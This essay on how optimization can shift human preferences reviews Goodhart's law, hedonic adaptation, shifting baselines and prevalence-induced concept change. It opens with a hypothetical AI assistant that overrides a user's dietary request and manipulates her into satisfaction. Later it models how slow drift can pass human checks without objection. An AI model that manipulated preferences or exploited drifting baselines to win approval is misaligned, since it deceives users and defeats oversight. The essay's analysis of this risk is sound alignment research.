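# How optimization can shift human preferences so that drifted outcomes look endorsed

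## What it means for approval to follow an outcome

People's preferences depend partly on their circumstances, so changing those circumstances can change the preferences. This is a problem for a system that takes people's approval as the sign that it has done well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an imaginary user, Alice. She has health problems, and she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her original request, soothes her and supports the unhealthy eating, and she ends up satisfied.

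Alice's satisfaction is real, and she endorses what the assistant did. Endorsement here means considered approval of an outcome, which is more than tolerating it or continuing to use the product. But when she made the request, she might have found the same outcome horrifying and called the assistant's influence manipulative. If the developers check their work by asking Alice at the end, they will conclude that the assistant did well.

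An optimizer is any process that selects actions to raise a score, such as a trained AI system, a recommender, or an institution with targets to meet. The score is usually a measurable proxy for what people care about. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart made a point about monetary policy that became Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. For example, when trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of trash from their pool, the dolphins hoarded trash and tore it up to hand in piece by piece. The number of pieces stopped tracking how clean the pool was once fish depended on it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that optimizing a proxy reward can lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*,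 argue that nobody can tell in advance when more optimization will start to do harm.

The dolphin trainers had an advantage over Alice because they could look at the pool, and their idea of a clean pool stayed the same while the dolphins learned to cheat. Alice's satisfaction was also a proxy, but her assistant raised it by changing her preferences, and no one else was in a position to complain.

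### Where values give clear answers

Charlie Steiner (2021) argues in *Goodhart: Endgame* that people have no true goal, although the usual account of Goodhart's law assumes one that the proxy misses. People are physical systems, so to say what somebody wants, an observer has to choose a simplified model of that person, and several models can fit the same brain and behavior.

Instead of true values, Steiner uses competent preferences. A person competently prefers two bananas to one if modeling them as having that preference reliably predicts their actions across a wide range of contexts, without making the model much more complicated. The preference is incompetent if the person's answer flips when they read the arguments for and against bananas in the opposite order, or when the question is worded differently. Steiner compares such preferences to the ideal gas law, which isn't fundamental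 but works well within its domain of validity. The range of situations in which people's values lead to clear and stable judgments can be called the settled region. Outside it, on this view, the notion of human preferences breaks down, so there is no right answer for even a better method to find.

People's values become unclear outside familiar cases, partly because people learn evaluative words from ordinary ones. Almost everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, but that agreement doesn't settle what happiness consists of. When people rate their lives from 0 to 10, the Scandinavian countries rank happiest, but Latin American countries rank highest for how much positive emotion people report. Moral theories diverge much more. Stealing from the poor is wrong under most of them, but they have incompatible implications for what someone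 with the power to rearrange the universe should do.

People's preferences can also be unsettled on practical questions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The 404 people in the analysis judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognize them. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair around 6 to 20 percent of the time. Their answers were most consistent when seven of the eight listed features favored the same patient, and less consistent when some features favored one patient and some the other. So preferences can be more or less settled, and these were less settled for hard choices than for easy ones.

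Machine-learning systems behave sensibly on inputs like those they trained on but can fail badly on others. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, sees no reason to expect human values to be different. He concludes that even an AI that sincerely tries to help could do damage. It could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in situations so new, that their moral development can't keep up and their values give essentially random answers. An AI that looks for what people like most may in effect be searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit a classifier's flaws. It might also, at people's own request, produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

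One objection to Dai is that people can reason explicitly and so notice when they are out of their depth. They have used explicit reasoning to cope with environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai agrees that intuition and reasoning check each other, but doubts that the check would hold against optimization much stronger than other humans can apply, since cults and conspiracy theories already get past it. That reply seems plausible, though the examples show only that the check sometimes fails, not how strong the optimization would have to be to defeat it.

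### The safeguard and its assumption

Both arguments support keeping the world inside the settled region and asking people at every step whether they accept the result. Steiner looks for schemes that are cautious about pushing the world into unfamiliar territory, and he relies on human supervisors to provide much of that caution. He expects this to work on average, but warns that some edge cases could disable the reactions people normally use to correct course. A commenter on the essay pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. A society that wants those technologies can't avoid unfamiliar territory, but it can take small steps and check often.

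But small steps with frequent checks are safe only if the region and the judges stay fixed. Suppose, in a toy model with invented numbers, that people object to any situation more than 10 units from their baseline, the level they treat as normal, and an optimizer moves the world 1 unit per step. If the baseline never moves, people object at the eleventh step. If the baseline instead closes a fifth of the remaining gap after each step, the gap approaches but never exceeds 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 units, so nobody ever objects. After a hundred steps, the world has drifted 100 units from where it started, ten times what people would have accepted in one move. In this model, people never object if the step is smaller than their tolerance multiplied by the fraction of the gap that closes each time. Whether real baselines follow events like this, and how completely, is an empirical question.

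Maier and colleagues notice the problem and give the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions change what its users do, so the target changes while the system is learning to meet it. They set the effect aside for simplicity, since they consider research on it too preliminary to build on, and argue as if the target were fixed.

Economists met this difficulty earlier. Welfare economics studies whether an economic arrangement leaves people better off, and it traditionally judges this by people's own preferences, without an outside view of which goods are worth having. In *Welfare Economics bei endogenen Präferenzen* (2002), the German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker asked what happens to this method if the economy also shapes those preferences. In a later lecture, *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* (2012), he compared the problem to measuring a table with a rod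 whose length depends on the length of the table. He believes this difficulty explains why economists held on so stubbornly to the assumption that preferences are fixed.

The lecture also describes a small, well-replicated case of a rod changing length. Give coffee mugs to 50 students out of 100, chosen at random, and ask everyone for a price. The owners value the mug substantially higher, on average, than the students who got nothing. Von Weizsäcker treats this as one instance of a general tendency to value one's present position more highly than one would from somewhere else, which he calls adaptive preferences. (Philosophers use the same term for something narrower, preferences that people lower to fit restricted options.)

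*Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) argues that the difficulty isn't fatal, because a rod can still measure if we know how its length changes. It proves theorems about when a consistent notion of progress survives. But this condition is hard to meet. In the mug experiment, comparing the 50 students who had mugs with the 50 who didn't shows how much ownership changed their valuations. For Alice, we have no comparable person who went without the assistant.

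Psychological evidence gives little reason to expect the judges' preferences to stay fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews a large body of this evidence and makes two points that bear on the safeguard. First, after people make a choice, they often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If so, people's preferences are easiest to shift near the edge of the settled region, where the safeguard needs them to be stable. Second, people favor a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate and like it less when they hear the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people for a preference helps shape the preference they form. A procedure that consults people at every step therefore influences them at least a little each time.

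### Four changes that look alike

When someone approves of something she would have refused a year ago, part of the difference may be noise. The kidney answers flipped within two weeks with no optimizer at work. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants seemed to simplify their decision rule over time, while others just fluctuated. If the change is more than noise, it could be any of four things, which Alice can illustrate.

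- She may have learned something true. Her doctor runs tests, the diet turns out to be doing her no harm, and she relaxes. What she wants is the same as before, and the earlier Alice would have agreed if she had seen the results.
- She may have got used to a change. She feels sluggish, but the sluggishness no longer bothers her. She would still rather be healthy, and she would switch back if somebody made it easy. Psychologists call this return of feelings toward their earlier level hedonic adaptation.
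- She may have forgotten the earlier state. She compares her present life with a faded memory of how she felt when she ate well, and a week of feeling that way again would bring the old verdict back.
- She may have come to want something else. She knows the facts and remembers how good health felt, and she cares about it less than she did.

In all four cases, Alice orders the burger and gives the assistant five stars. Telling the cases apart requires information that a satisfaction score doesn't capture, such as whether she would go back if nothing made it difficult. The cases also call for different responses. If Alice has learned something true, her later verdict is better. If she has forgotten something, her earlier verdict rested on more information. If she now wants something else, neither verdict corrects a mistake in the other, and better information won't settle which should count.

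Real cases mix changes in preferences, beliefs and emotions, and one kind of change can look like another. Soothing Alice's justified worry, for example, gives her a false belief, but from outside this looks like learning. Carroll and colleagues combine all three into a single "cognitive state". This suits their formal model of changing rewards, because a system scored by approval gains whichever of the three it shifts. But deciding whether the approval deserves any weight requires telling them apart.

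It is sometimes unclear whether a person has learned something or come to want something else. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who starts by treating quality and cost as equally important, sees that cost hardly varies among the available options, and then gives quality more weight. That person has learned a fact about the options, but Fourati and colleagues hold that the person's standard has also changed, because in some tasks the standard isn't fully settled until people have engaged with concrete candidates. Where a preference had no definite content to begin with, the later judgment doesn't contradict an earlier one.

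Recent experiments show how hard the sorting can be with real people. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose whether to tell a human or a chatbot about an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation. Only those who had chosen the chatbot rated its support above a human's. Yet talking to the chatbot made people more willing to pick it next time, whether or not they had originally chosen it. In another study, run with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI for 28 days. Their preferences moved toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

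People may have become more willing to choose the AI again because they learned what it was like. Someone who expected a cold machine may find it better than feared, though not better than a friend, and reasonably become more willing to use it. Habit could also explain some of the shift, though familiarity with the software alone doesn't easily explain why there was no shift when the conversations stayed impersonal. A month of confiding in a chatbot may also dull people's memory of what a friend offers, or lead them to want a listener who never needs anything back. Each of these changes would be expected to raise people's stated willingness to choose the AI again.

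## How feelings return toward their earlier level after a change

Alice's sluggishness may have stopped bothering her simply because she felt it every day. One of the first formal accounts of such adjustment came from research on perception. In 1947 the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus against an adaptation level, the level that produces no response in them. He took this level to be the average of the stimuli a person had met so far. A suitcase therefore feels heavy to someone who has been carrying books and light to someone who has been carrying furniture.

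Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied the idea to happiness in 1971. Someone who gets a raise compares the new salary with the old one and with what similar people earn. The raise is pleasant at first, but the new salary soon feels normal, and it takes another raise to bring the pleasure back. This pattern became known as the hedonic treadmill. Luhmann and Intelisano, in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well Being*, quote Brickman and Campbell's conclusion that pleasure, as a goal, is "an ever-receding illusion" for anyone who keeps making evaluative judgments.

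### The adaptation rule

Helson's average gives a dinner eaten last year as much weight as one eaten last week, which can't be right. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, describe a common rule that fixes this. Let x be the present level of something a person cares about, such as income or hours of sunshine, and let b be the person's baseline. After each period, the baseline moves a fraction α of the way toward x:

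new b = b + α(x − b)

The felt change is x − b, the current level minus the baseline. After each step, the baseline closes a fraction α of that gap. If α is 1, the baseline moves all the way to the current level, and if α is 0, it never moves. The toy model in the previous section used this rule with α = 0.2.

Frederick and Loewenstein work through a week with α = 0.5. Suppose a salesman has always sold three encyclopedias a day.

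| Day | Sold (x) | Baseline (b) | Felt change (x − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Wednesday | 12 | 4 | +8 |
| Thursday | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Friday | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Sunday | 5 | 5.25 | −0.25 |

He sells five on both Tuesday and Friday, but Tuesday feels good and Friday feels bad because Wednesday's twelve sales raised his baseline. From Friday on, his sales stay at five and his disappointment halves each day. In general, if x stays constant for n periods, a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ of the original feeling remains.

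The rule is too simple. Even a mediocre pizza is pleasant, so for some experiences Frederick and Loewenstein add a constant to the felt change, and this constant doesn't fade. People may also adapt faster to improvements than to deteriorations, in which case they would notice a slow decline for longer than a single α suggests. And the baseline doesn't always follow recent experience. Judging from their memoirs, Russian émigrés who lost their wealth in the 1917 revolution seem to have felt poor for the rest of their lives, because they still compared what they had with what they had owned decades before. Prisoners often find the end of a sentence harder to bear than the middle, presumably because they have begun to compare their cell with freedom. When people judge their situation against a vivid memory or a definite expectation, gradual change can't easily shift that standard.

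The rule also leaves out desensitization, a second way for feelings to weaken. Frederick and Loewenstein imagine a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. If his baseline shifts, the cell comes to feel neutral and he becomes more sensitive to small differences, so a nine-foot cell is worth some effort to him. If he instead becomes desensitized, all differences matter less to him and he stops trying to change anything. A prisoner whose baseline had shifted would still complain if the guards made his cell smaller, but a desensitized prisoner might not, so asking him about each change would be much less of a safeguard.

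### From fixed set points to lasting losses

The best-known evidence for the treadmill is a 1978 study by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralyzed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22 others. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The accidents had happened within the past year, yet the victims' rating was above the midpoint of the scale. Frederick and Loewenstein note that many readers took that rating as evidence of remarkable adaptation.

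The study doesn't support a claim that strong. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group, and the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real benefit from winning. Nobody had measured these people's happiness beforehand, so the study couldn't show that anyone had returned to an earlier level. In *Is Happiness Relative?* (1991), the Dutch sociologist Ruut Veenhoven examined this claim and a similar one, that people in poor countries are as happy as people in rich ones, and found both untrue.

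Set-point theory nonetheless became the dominant view. It holds that each person has a level of happiness, fixed largely by genes and personality, and returns to it after good or bad events. According to *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* (2024), the psychologists David Lykken and Auke Tellegen concluded that adaptation was quick, complete and inevitable.

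Panel studies are a better test because researchers interview the same people year after year, so they have scores from before the event. Richard Lucas, Ed Diener and colleagues used 15 years of interviews with more than 24,000 people in Germany. On average, people who married became a little more satisfied with life, then returned to their earlier level within a few years. Widowed people took most of a decade to get close to their earlier level. People who lost their jobs hadn't fully recovered their earlier satisfaction even after they found new ones.

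In 2007, Lucas followed 679 people in a German panel and 272 in a British one from several years before they became disabled to several years after. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the panel and the severity of the disability, and then recovered little. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* (2024) quotes Diener and colleagues as saying that people adapted completely to marriage but had not fully adapted to unemployment or severe disability even after many years. Lucas kept the idea that happiness is fairly stable but dropped the claim that adaptation is inevitable.

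Noise is a more ordinary exception. In a study that Frederick and Loewenstein describe, a researcher interviewed residents four months and sixteen months after a highway opened nearby. They were as irritated the second time as the first, and the share who said they would never adjust rose from 30 to 52 percent. Repeated interviews can draw attention to a nuisance, so the researcher also interviewed two other groups once each, one at four months and the other at sixteen. Fewer than a third of the first group mentioned the highway, unprompted, as something they disliked about the neighborhood, compared with more than half of the second.

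People don't adapt merely because time passes. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether the prospect of reversing a change might hinder adaptation. They studied 71 patients who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation, in which a surgeon reroutes the bowel to an opening in the abdomen and waste collects in a bag. The opening was permanent for 30 patients, while the other 41 expected that surgeons might be able to reverse theirs. Over six months, life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale in the permanent group. It fell from 4.44 to 3.95 in the other group, though that decline wasn't statistically significant. The two groups reported similar trouble with symptoms.

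The study was small, with only 33 patients in the comparison of first and last surveys, and patients could not be randomly assigned to the two operations. If the result holds, though, people may keep complaining about a change while they think it can be undone, and stop once they think it can't. Anyone who relies on complaints to detect harm could then miss it, because the silence would reflect people's expectations more than the change itself.

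### Patients, former patients and the public

People who have adapted to a condition tend to judge it differently from people who haven't. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, studied 49 people with kidney failure, who needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week, and 49 healthy people matched to them by age, race, sex and education. For a week, each participant carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times through the day. At each beep, they rated the mood they had just been in from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

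| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mood they predicted for a life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Mood patients predicted if they had never been ill | 1.16 | (not asked) |

The gap between 0.70 and 0.83 could be due to chance, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected a gap of 0.23. The patients rated their health much worse than the healthy group did, so they weren't denying their illness. Both groups overestimated how much the illness affected mood. The healthy people expected dialysis to make them miserable, and the patients thought that without kidney disease they would have been happier than the healthy people actually were.

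Only 35 percent of the patients Riis and colleagues approached agreed to take part, which could have biased the sample toward cheerful people. The researchers checked this by asking those who declined about their typical mood, and got a similar average of 0.74. They couldn't rule out that illness had changed what patients meant by "very pleasant", a possibility that needs separate tests.

These results are harder to reconcile with Lucas's panels, in which disabled people recovered little. Part of the explanation may be that events can affect mood and life satisfaction differently. In 2012 Maike Luhmann and colleagues combined longitudinal data from 188 publications, covering 65,911 people, and found that most life events affected people's overall judgment of their lives more strongly and consistently than their moods. But the dialysis patients also reported nearly the same life satisfaction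 as the healthy group, so this can't fully explain the difference. The conditions also differ, and Riis and colleagues had no measurements from before the illness. They found that the patients were about as happy as similar healthy people, which is weaker evidence of adaptation than seeing the same people's happiness fall and recover.

Colostomies allow a further comparison because some patients have them reversed and so have lived both with and without one. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had regained normal bowel function, and 567 members of the public. They used the time trade-off method, in which respondents imagine having ten years to live with a colostomy and say how much of that time they would give up to live the rest without one. The more time they would give up, the worse they think the condition is.

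In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) report that current colostomy patients would give up a median of 18 out of 120 months of life, or 15 percent, to live without a colostomy. Former patients judged life with a colostomy to be much worse, and their valuations were close to the public's. In *QALYs versus Experience*, Kahneman (2008) reports that former patients assigned twice as large a loss to the colostomy as current patients did, but that current patients, former patients and healthy people differed little, if at all, in how happy they were when surveyed.

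### Why no group is obviously the better judge

Former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, yet their answers resembled those of people who had never had one. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues suspect that the former patients weren't really remembering. The patients may have started from a theory of what a colostomy must do to a person's life and reconstructed the past to fit it, which would explain the resemblance.

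Current patients know what their condition is like from day to day but may misjudge life without it, as the dialysis patients seem to have done when they imagined never having been ill. Healthy people may instead misjudge life with it. Kahneman thinks that when researchers ask a sighted person to value life as a blind one, they measure how frightening blindness is, and people's fear of an illness is generally greater than the unhappiness of the patients who have it.

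People who expect to adapt can also be wrong. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* (2013) followed 44 patients with spinal cord injuries. They expected their rating of their own health to rise by 0.16 between the first interview and the third, but it rose by only 0.06, an increase that could have been due to chance.

Even perfectly informed people could disagree, however. Kahneman explains the colostomy results with prospect theory, which he developed with Amos Tversky. It holds that people value changes from a reference point instead of final states. A colostomy is a loss to a healthy person, while a patient treats it as the status quo and would see normal bowel function as a gain. Since losses usually weigh more than gains of the same size, the patient and the healthy person can value the same difference differently without either being mistaken about any fact. *It must be awful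 for them* (2006) likewise suggests that the gap between patients and other people may reflect their perspectives, and that neither group is simply overvaluing or undervaluing the condition. The students with and without mugs disagreed about prices in a similar way, and the owners' greater experience of mugs is no reason to call their price the correct one.

### What a late satisfaction score leaves out

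Under the adaptation rule, feelings return close to zero wherever x settles. For example, suppose one person rises from level 3 to level 5 while another falls from 7 to 5. On the first day they feel +2 and −2. If α is 0.5, four days later they feel +0.125 and −0.125, a difference that an ordinary survey would miss, and both report that things are fine. A satisfaction score taken soon after a change can show whether life got better or worse, but one taken after adaptation gives little indication of which.

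Late scores can still reveal some harms. In the panels, losses from unemployment and disability remained visible years later, and the highway residents stayed annoyed. An optimizer that put people out of work or built a highway near their homes would probably keep getting bad ratings. Adaptation hides a change well only when feelings recover, and the evidence suggests that recovery varies a great deal between kinds of change.

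The colostomy patients show another limit. Their moods were nearly normal, but they would still have given up more than a year of life to be rid of the condition. In a study of dialysis patients that Loewenstein and Ubel cite, many would have given up over half their remaining years for working kidneys. These patients' feelings had adapted, but they had not come to endorse their situation. A developer who asked only how they felt would have concluded that nothing was wrong, and would have missed an important loss that they revealed when asked what they would trade to go back. Current colostomy patients would have given up less than former ones, so adaptation may affect answers about trades too, but those answers still reveal much more of the loss than reports of mood do.

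### Is adaptation a real gain?

A defender of satisfaction scores can reply that there is no error to correct. If dialysis patients feel about as good as healthy people, then their lives are going about as well, and the people who pity them are mistaken. Frederick and Loewenstein point out that adaptation protects people, since prolonged fear and stress can damage the body, and keeps them from wasting effort on what they can't change. Kahneman has argued that public policy should give weight to how people's lives feel to them, partly because their choices are poor evidence of it. On that view, a patient who would give up years of life for working kidneys may be underestimating how well she has adapted.

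Loewenstein and Ubel agree that the good moods are real and don't think better measurement would make them disappear. But they object that moods leave out things people reasonably care about, such as meaning and the range of activities open to them. Policymakers guided by mood alone might treat a rise in paraplegia as almost harmless.

They also cite a test of whether people want to avoid disability only because they forget that they would adapt. Researchers asked participants to think about how their feelings after past events had faded. This raised participants' estimates of the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. In a further experiment, however, it didn't significantly change how much life participants would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid being disabled. Participants seem to have cared about more than how they would feel. They weren't disabled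 and their choices were hypothetical, so the result can't settle what patients themselves should want, but it makes forgetfulness alone a less convincing explanation.

Adaptation makes people better off than they would be if they stayed miserable. A prisoner who has come to terms with his cell is better off than one who hasn't, but that doesn't settle whether an optimizer should have put him there. Only someone who thinks that mood is all that matters can infer from his contentment that he lost nothing. On that view, most improvements to which people fully adapt are worth only the brief pleasure they bring, including many that an optimizer might offer as proof of its success. Loewenstein and Ubel don't treat choice as the final standard either, because people choose impulsively and mispredict what will make them happy. They conclude that any judgment of welfare has to combine evidence about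 feelings with evidence about preferences, in proportions that depend on the case.

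## How the standard of what counts as normal moves

The colostomy patients knew that they had lost something, and many would have traded months of life to get it back. Someone who never knew the earlier state can't make that comparison. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that this had happened in his own profession. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks they found at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. By the time the next generation started work, the stocks had shrunk further, and the smaller stocks became the new normal. In Pauly's account, the scientists still care about fish and may object to the decline they see, but each generation misses the losses from before it started work.

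Pauly relied on stories as much as on data, and he wanted fisheries scientists to treat such stories as evidence of what the sea once held. In one, a colleague's grandfather, who fished between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s, complained that bluefin tuna, which he couldn't sell, tangled his mackerel nets.

### Forgetting and never knowing

Sarah Papworth and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, distinguished two processes. In generational amnesia, younger people don't know what conditions were like before their time. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change forget it and believe that things were always as they are now. To diagnose either one, researchers need independent evidence that the environment changed, because an older person's memories of bigger fish could be nostalgia. They asked residents of a Yorkshire village about local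 birds and reported signs of both processes.

The old can describe the past to young people who don't know what it was like, but if the old have forgotten it too, anyone who wants to check on a slow change has to rely on records.

Most of the field evidence concerns differences between generations. For example, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs, and few of the young fishers realized that large species had ever been common. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how older and younger people saw their environment and its changes. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction. The pattern was strongest for natural resources, mainly fish (22 of 23 measures), and weaker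 for climate (24 of 31).

Soga and Gaston acknowledge that this tally has weaknesses. It counts small and large studies equally and ignores the size of the difference. Fisheries researchers often set out to find an age gap, and they may not have published studies that found none. None of the studies followed the same people over time. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was, although nearly all the studies took place where the environment had deteriorated.

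In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey and colleagues compared 330 people's memories of ten British bird species with long-term survey data. Older people's answers agreed better with the data, so their higher baselines weren't just nostalgia. Older people were also more likely than younger people to see a need to protect three declining species.

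Professionals may be less vulnerable. For *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021), researchers interviewed 44 people in England who manage or monitor birds or set targets for their numbers. Experience had no significant effect on what they thought the current, maximum or target numbers were for any of six species. The differences were too small to matter much in practice, even if a larger sample had confirmed them. This may be because these people work with written counts, though the interviews couldn't test that.

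Written records don't always solve the problem, because their writers have baselines too. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares archives from northern China that describe wet and dry years between 1470 and 1900 with tree rings, which reflect rainfall and don't depend on human judgment. The two sources agreed better when the researchers rescored the tree-ring series against windows of 20 to 40 years instead of the whole period. The chroniclers seem to have judged a drought's severity by what their own generation had lived through.

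The improvement was modest. The best window averaged 33 years and raised an already low correlation by at most about 20 percent. Tree rings are also a rough guide to rainfall, since their correlation with twentieth-century measurements was only 0.35. If the result holds, it suggests that an archive preserves a standard only if it contains measurements. When a chronicler writes that a year was severely dry, later readers have to guess how much rain he considered normal.

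### Weather that people stop mentioning

Moore, Obradovich and Lehner (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied how people's standard for normal weather moves within a single lifetime as conditions change. According to UC Davis, the team sampled 2.18 billion location-tagged Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016 to find which temperatures people posted about. People often posted about temperatures that were unusual for the place and time of year, but posted about them less when the same temperatures recurred year after year. The estimates implied that people judged the weather against what they had experienced roughly two to eight years earlier.

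Moore and colleagues also analyzed the mood of the posts. People stopped remarking on historically extreme temperatures, but those temperatures made them just as unhappy as before. Counting complaints about the heat would therefore wrongly suggest that people had adapted to it. The dialysis patients had shown the opposite pattern, with nearly normal moods but a strong wish to be rid of their condition.

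The study measures what people find worth mentioning, which isn't quite the same as what they remember, so it doesn't prove that individuals forget past conditions. Someone may know that summers used to be cooler but be tired of saying so. Still, a safeguard that relies on people speaking up would fail whether they had forgotten how things were or had just stopped mentioning it.

People still notice some extremes. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* uses survey answers from 1,605 people about how 2022 compared with earlier years. Those who had experienced more record-hot days rated the daytime heat as worse, even after the researchers controlled for other aspects of the weather. The effect was small, at less than a hundredth of a point per record day on a five-point scale. Records may stand out because they are defined by comparison with the whole past,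 and forecasters and newspapers make that comparison for people.

### Judging a case by the cases around it

Standards can also move within an hour, without anyone forgetting anything. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For one group, the researchers then lowered that share in steps to 6 percent. By the end, this group called some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. Another group, whose mix of dots stayed the same, gave the same answers throughout.

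The students' concept of blue expanded even when the researchers told them in advance that blue dots would become less common. It also expanded in another version, where the researchers asked students to answer consistently and offered some of them a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent participants. The bonus may have helped a little, since the estimated effect was about 30 percent smaller with it than in the group given no special instructions, but the shift was still clear.

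The same thing happened with harder judgments. As threatening faces became rare, students saw more of the ambiguous faces as threats. In another task, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching instead. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the borderline ones.

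In all of these tasks the judges became stricter because bad cases were becoming rarer. An optimizer that makes things worse would make bad cases more common, and Levari and colleagues tested an increase only with dots. When the share of dots from the blue end rose from 6 to 50 percent, students became less likely to call intermediate dots blue. It is reasonable to guess that ethical judgment works the same way, and that a board seeing more and more unethical proposals would begin to approve borderline ones, but these experiments don't establish that.

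Two details limit how much the experiments can explain. First, the boundary between purple and blue moved in the middle of the range, but students classified plainly purple and plainly blue dots as before. Second, an abrupt drop in blue dots produced the same shift as a gradual one. In this case people's judgments followed the recent mix of examples, so slowing the change would neither protect people more nor make the shift harder to notice.

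Nobody told these students whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that feedback changes the result. When people learned after each answer whether it was correct, they became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue as blue dots grew rare. Visual search researchers had long seen this pattern, in which people miss targets that seldom appear. Feedback therefore moved the boundary rather than holding it still. Feedback also requires someone who knows the right answer and whose own standard hasn't moved, and for questions of value it's often unclear who that would be.

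### How much drift can pass without an objection

None of these studies measures how far a standard could move in total, but the earlier toy model, again with invented numbers, can show what that depends on. If a situation gets worse by δ units a month, the gap between it and the person's baseline settles at δ/α. In this example, the person objects when the gap exceeds 5 units.

With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, the gap settles at 4.5 units and the person never objects. After ten years the situation has moved 0.9 × 120 = 108 units, more than twenty times the largest single step the person would have accepted. With a slightly faster drift of 1.1 units a month, the gap heads toward 5.5 units, and the person objects in the eleventh month, after the situation has moved only 12.1 units.

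This assumes that people adapt completely. Suppose instead that they adapt 90 percent of the way, because they still give some weight to where they started. Let x be the total distance from the start and c the degree of adaptation, here 0.9. The moving baseline trails the situation by δ/α, so it stands at x − δ/α. The person compares the present with c times that baseline, which gives a gap of:

x − c(x − δ/α) = (1 − c)x + cδ/α

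The second term is constant, but the first grows with every step. When c is 0.9, the first term alone reaches 5 at x = 50, so no drift can pass 50 units unnoticed, however slow it is. The table gives the month in which the person first objects, counting the early months when the gap is still building up.

| Drift per month | Complete adaptation (c = 1) | 90 percent adaptation (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
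| 0.1 | never | after 38 years, at 45.6 units |
| 0.5 | never | after 4 years and 8 months, at 28 units |
| 0.9 | never | in month 14, at 12.6 units |
| 1.1 | in month 11, at 12.1 units | in month 9, at 9.9 units |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has estimated α, c and the point of objection together for a real change, and real people differ in all three. In the model, what matters most is how much of their original standard people keep. Keeping even a little limits drift that would otherwise be unlimited, although the limit may still be ten times what people would have accepted at once. The Russian émigrés who went on comparing their lives with what they had owned before 1917 kept much more of their original standard than that.

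Generational amnesia weakens this protection. A person born after 40 units of drift starts from there, gives no weight to the original situation, and might tolerate up to 50 units more. The limit then applies to each generation separately, so total drift has no limit unless younger people learn the original standard from older people or good records.

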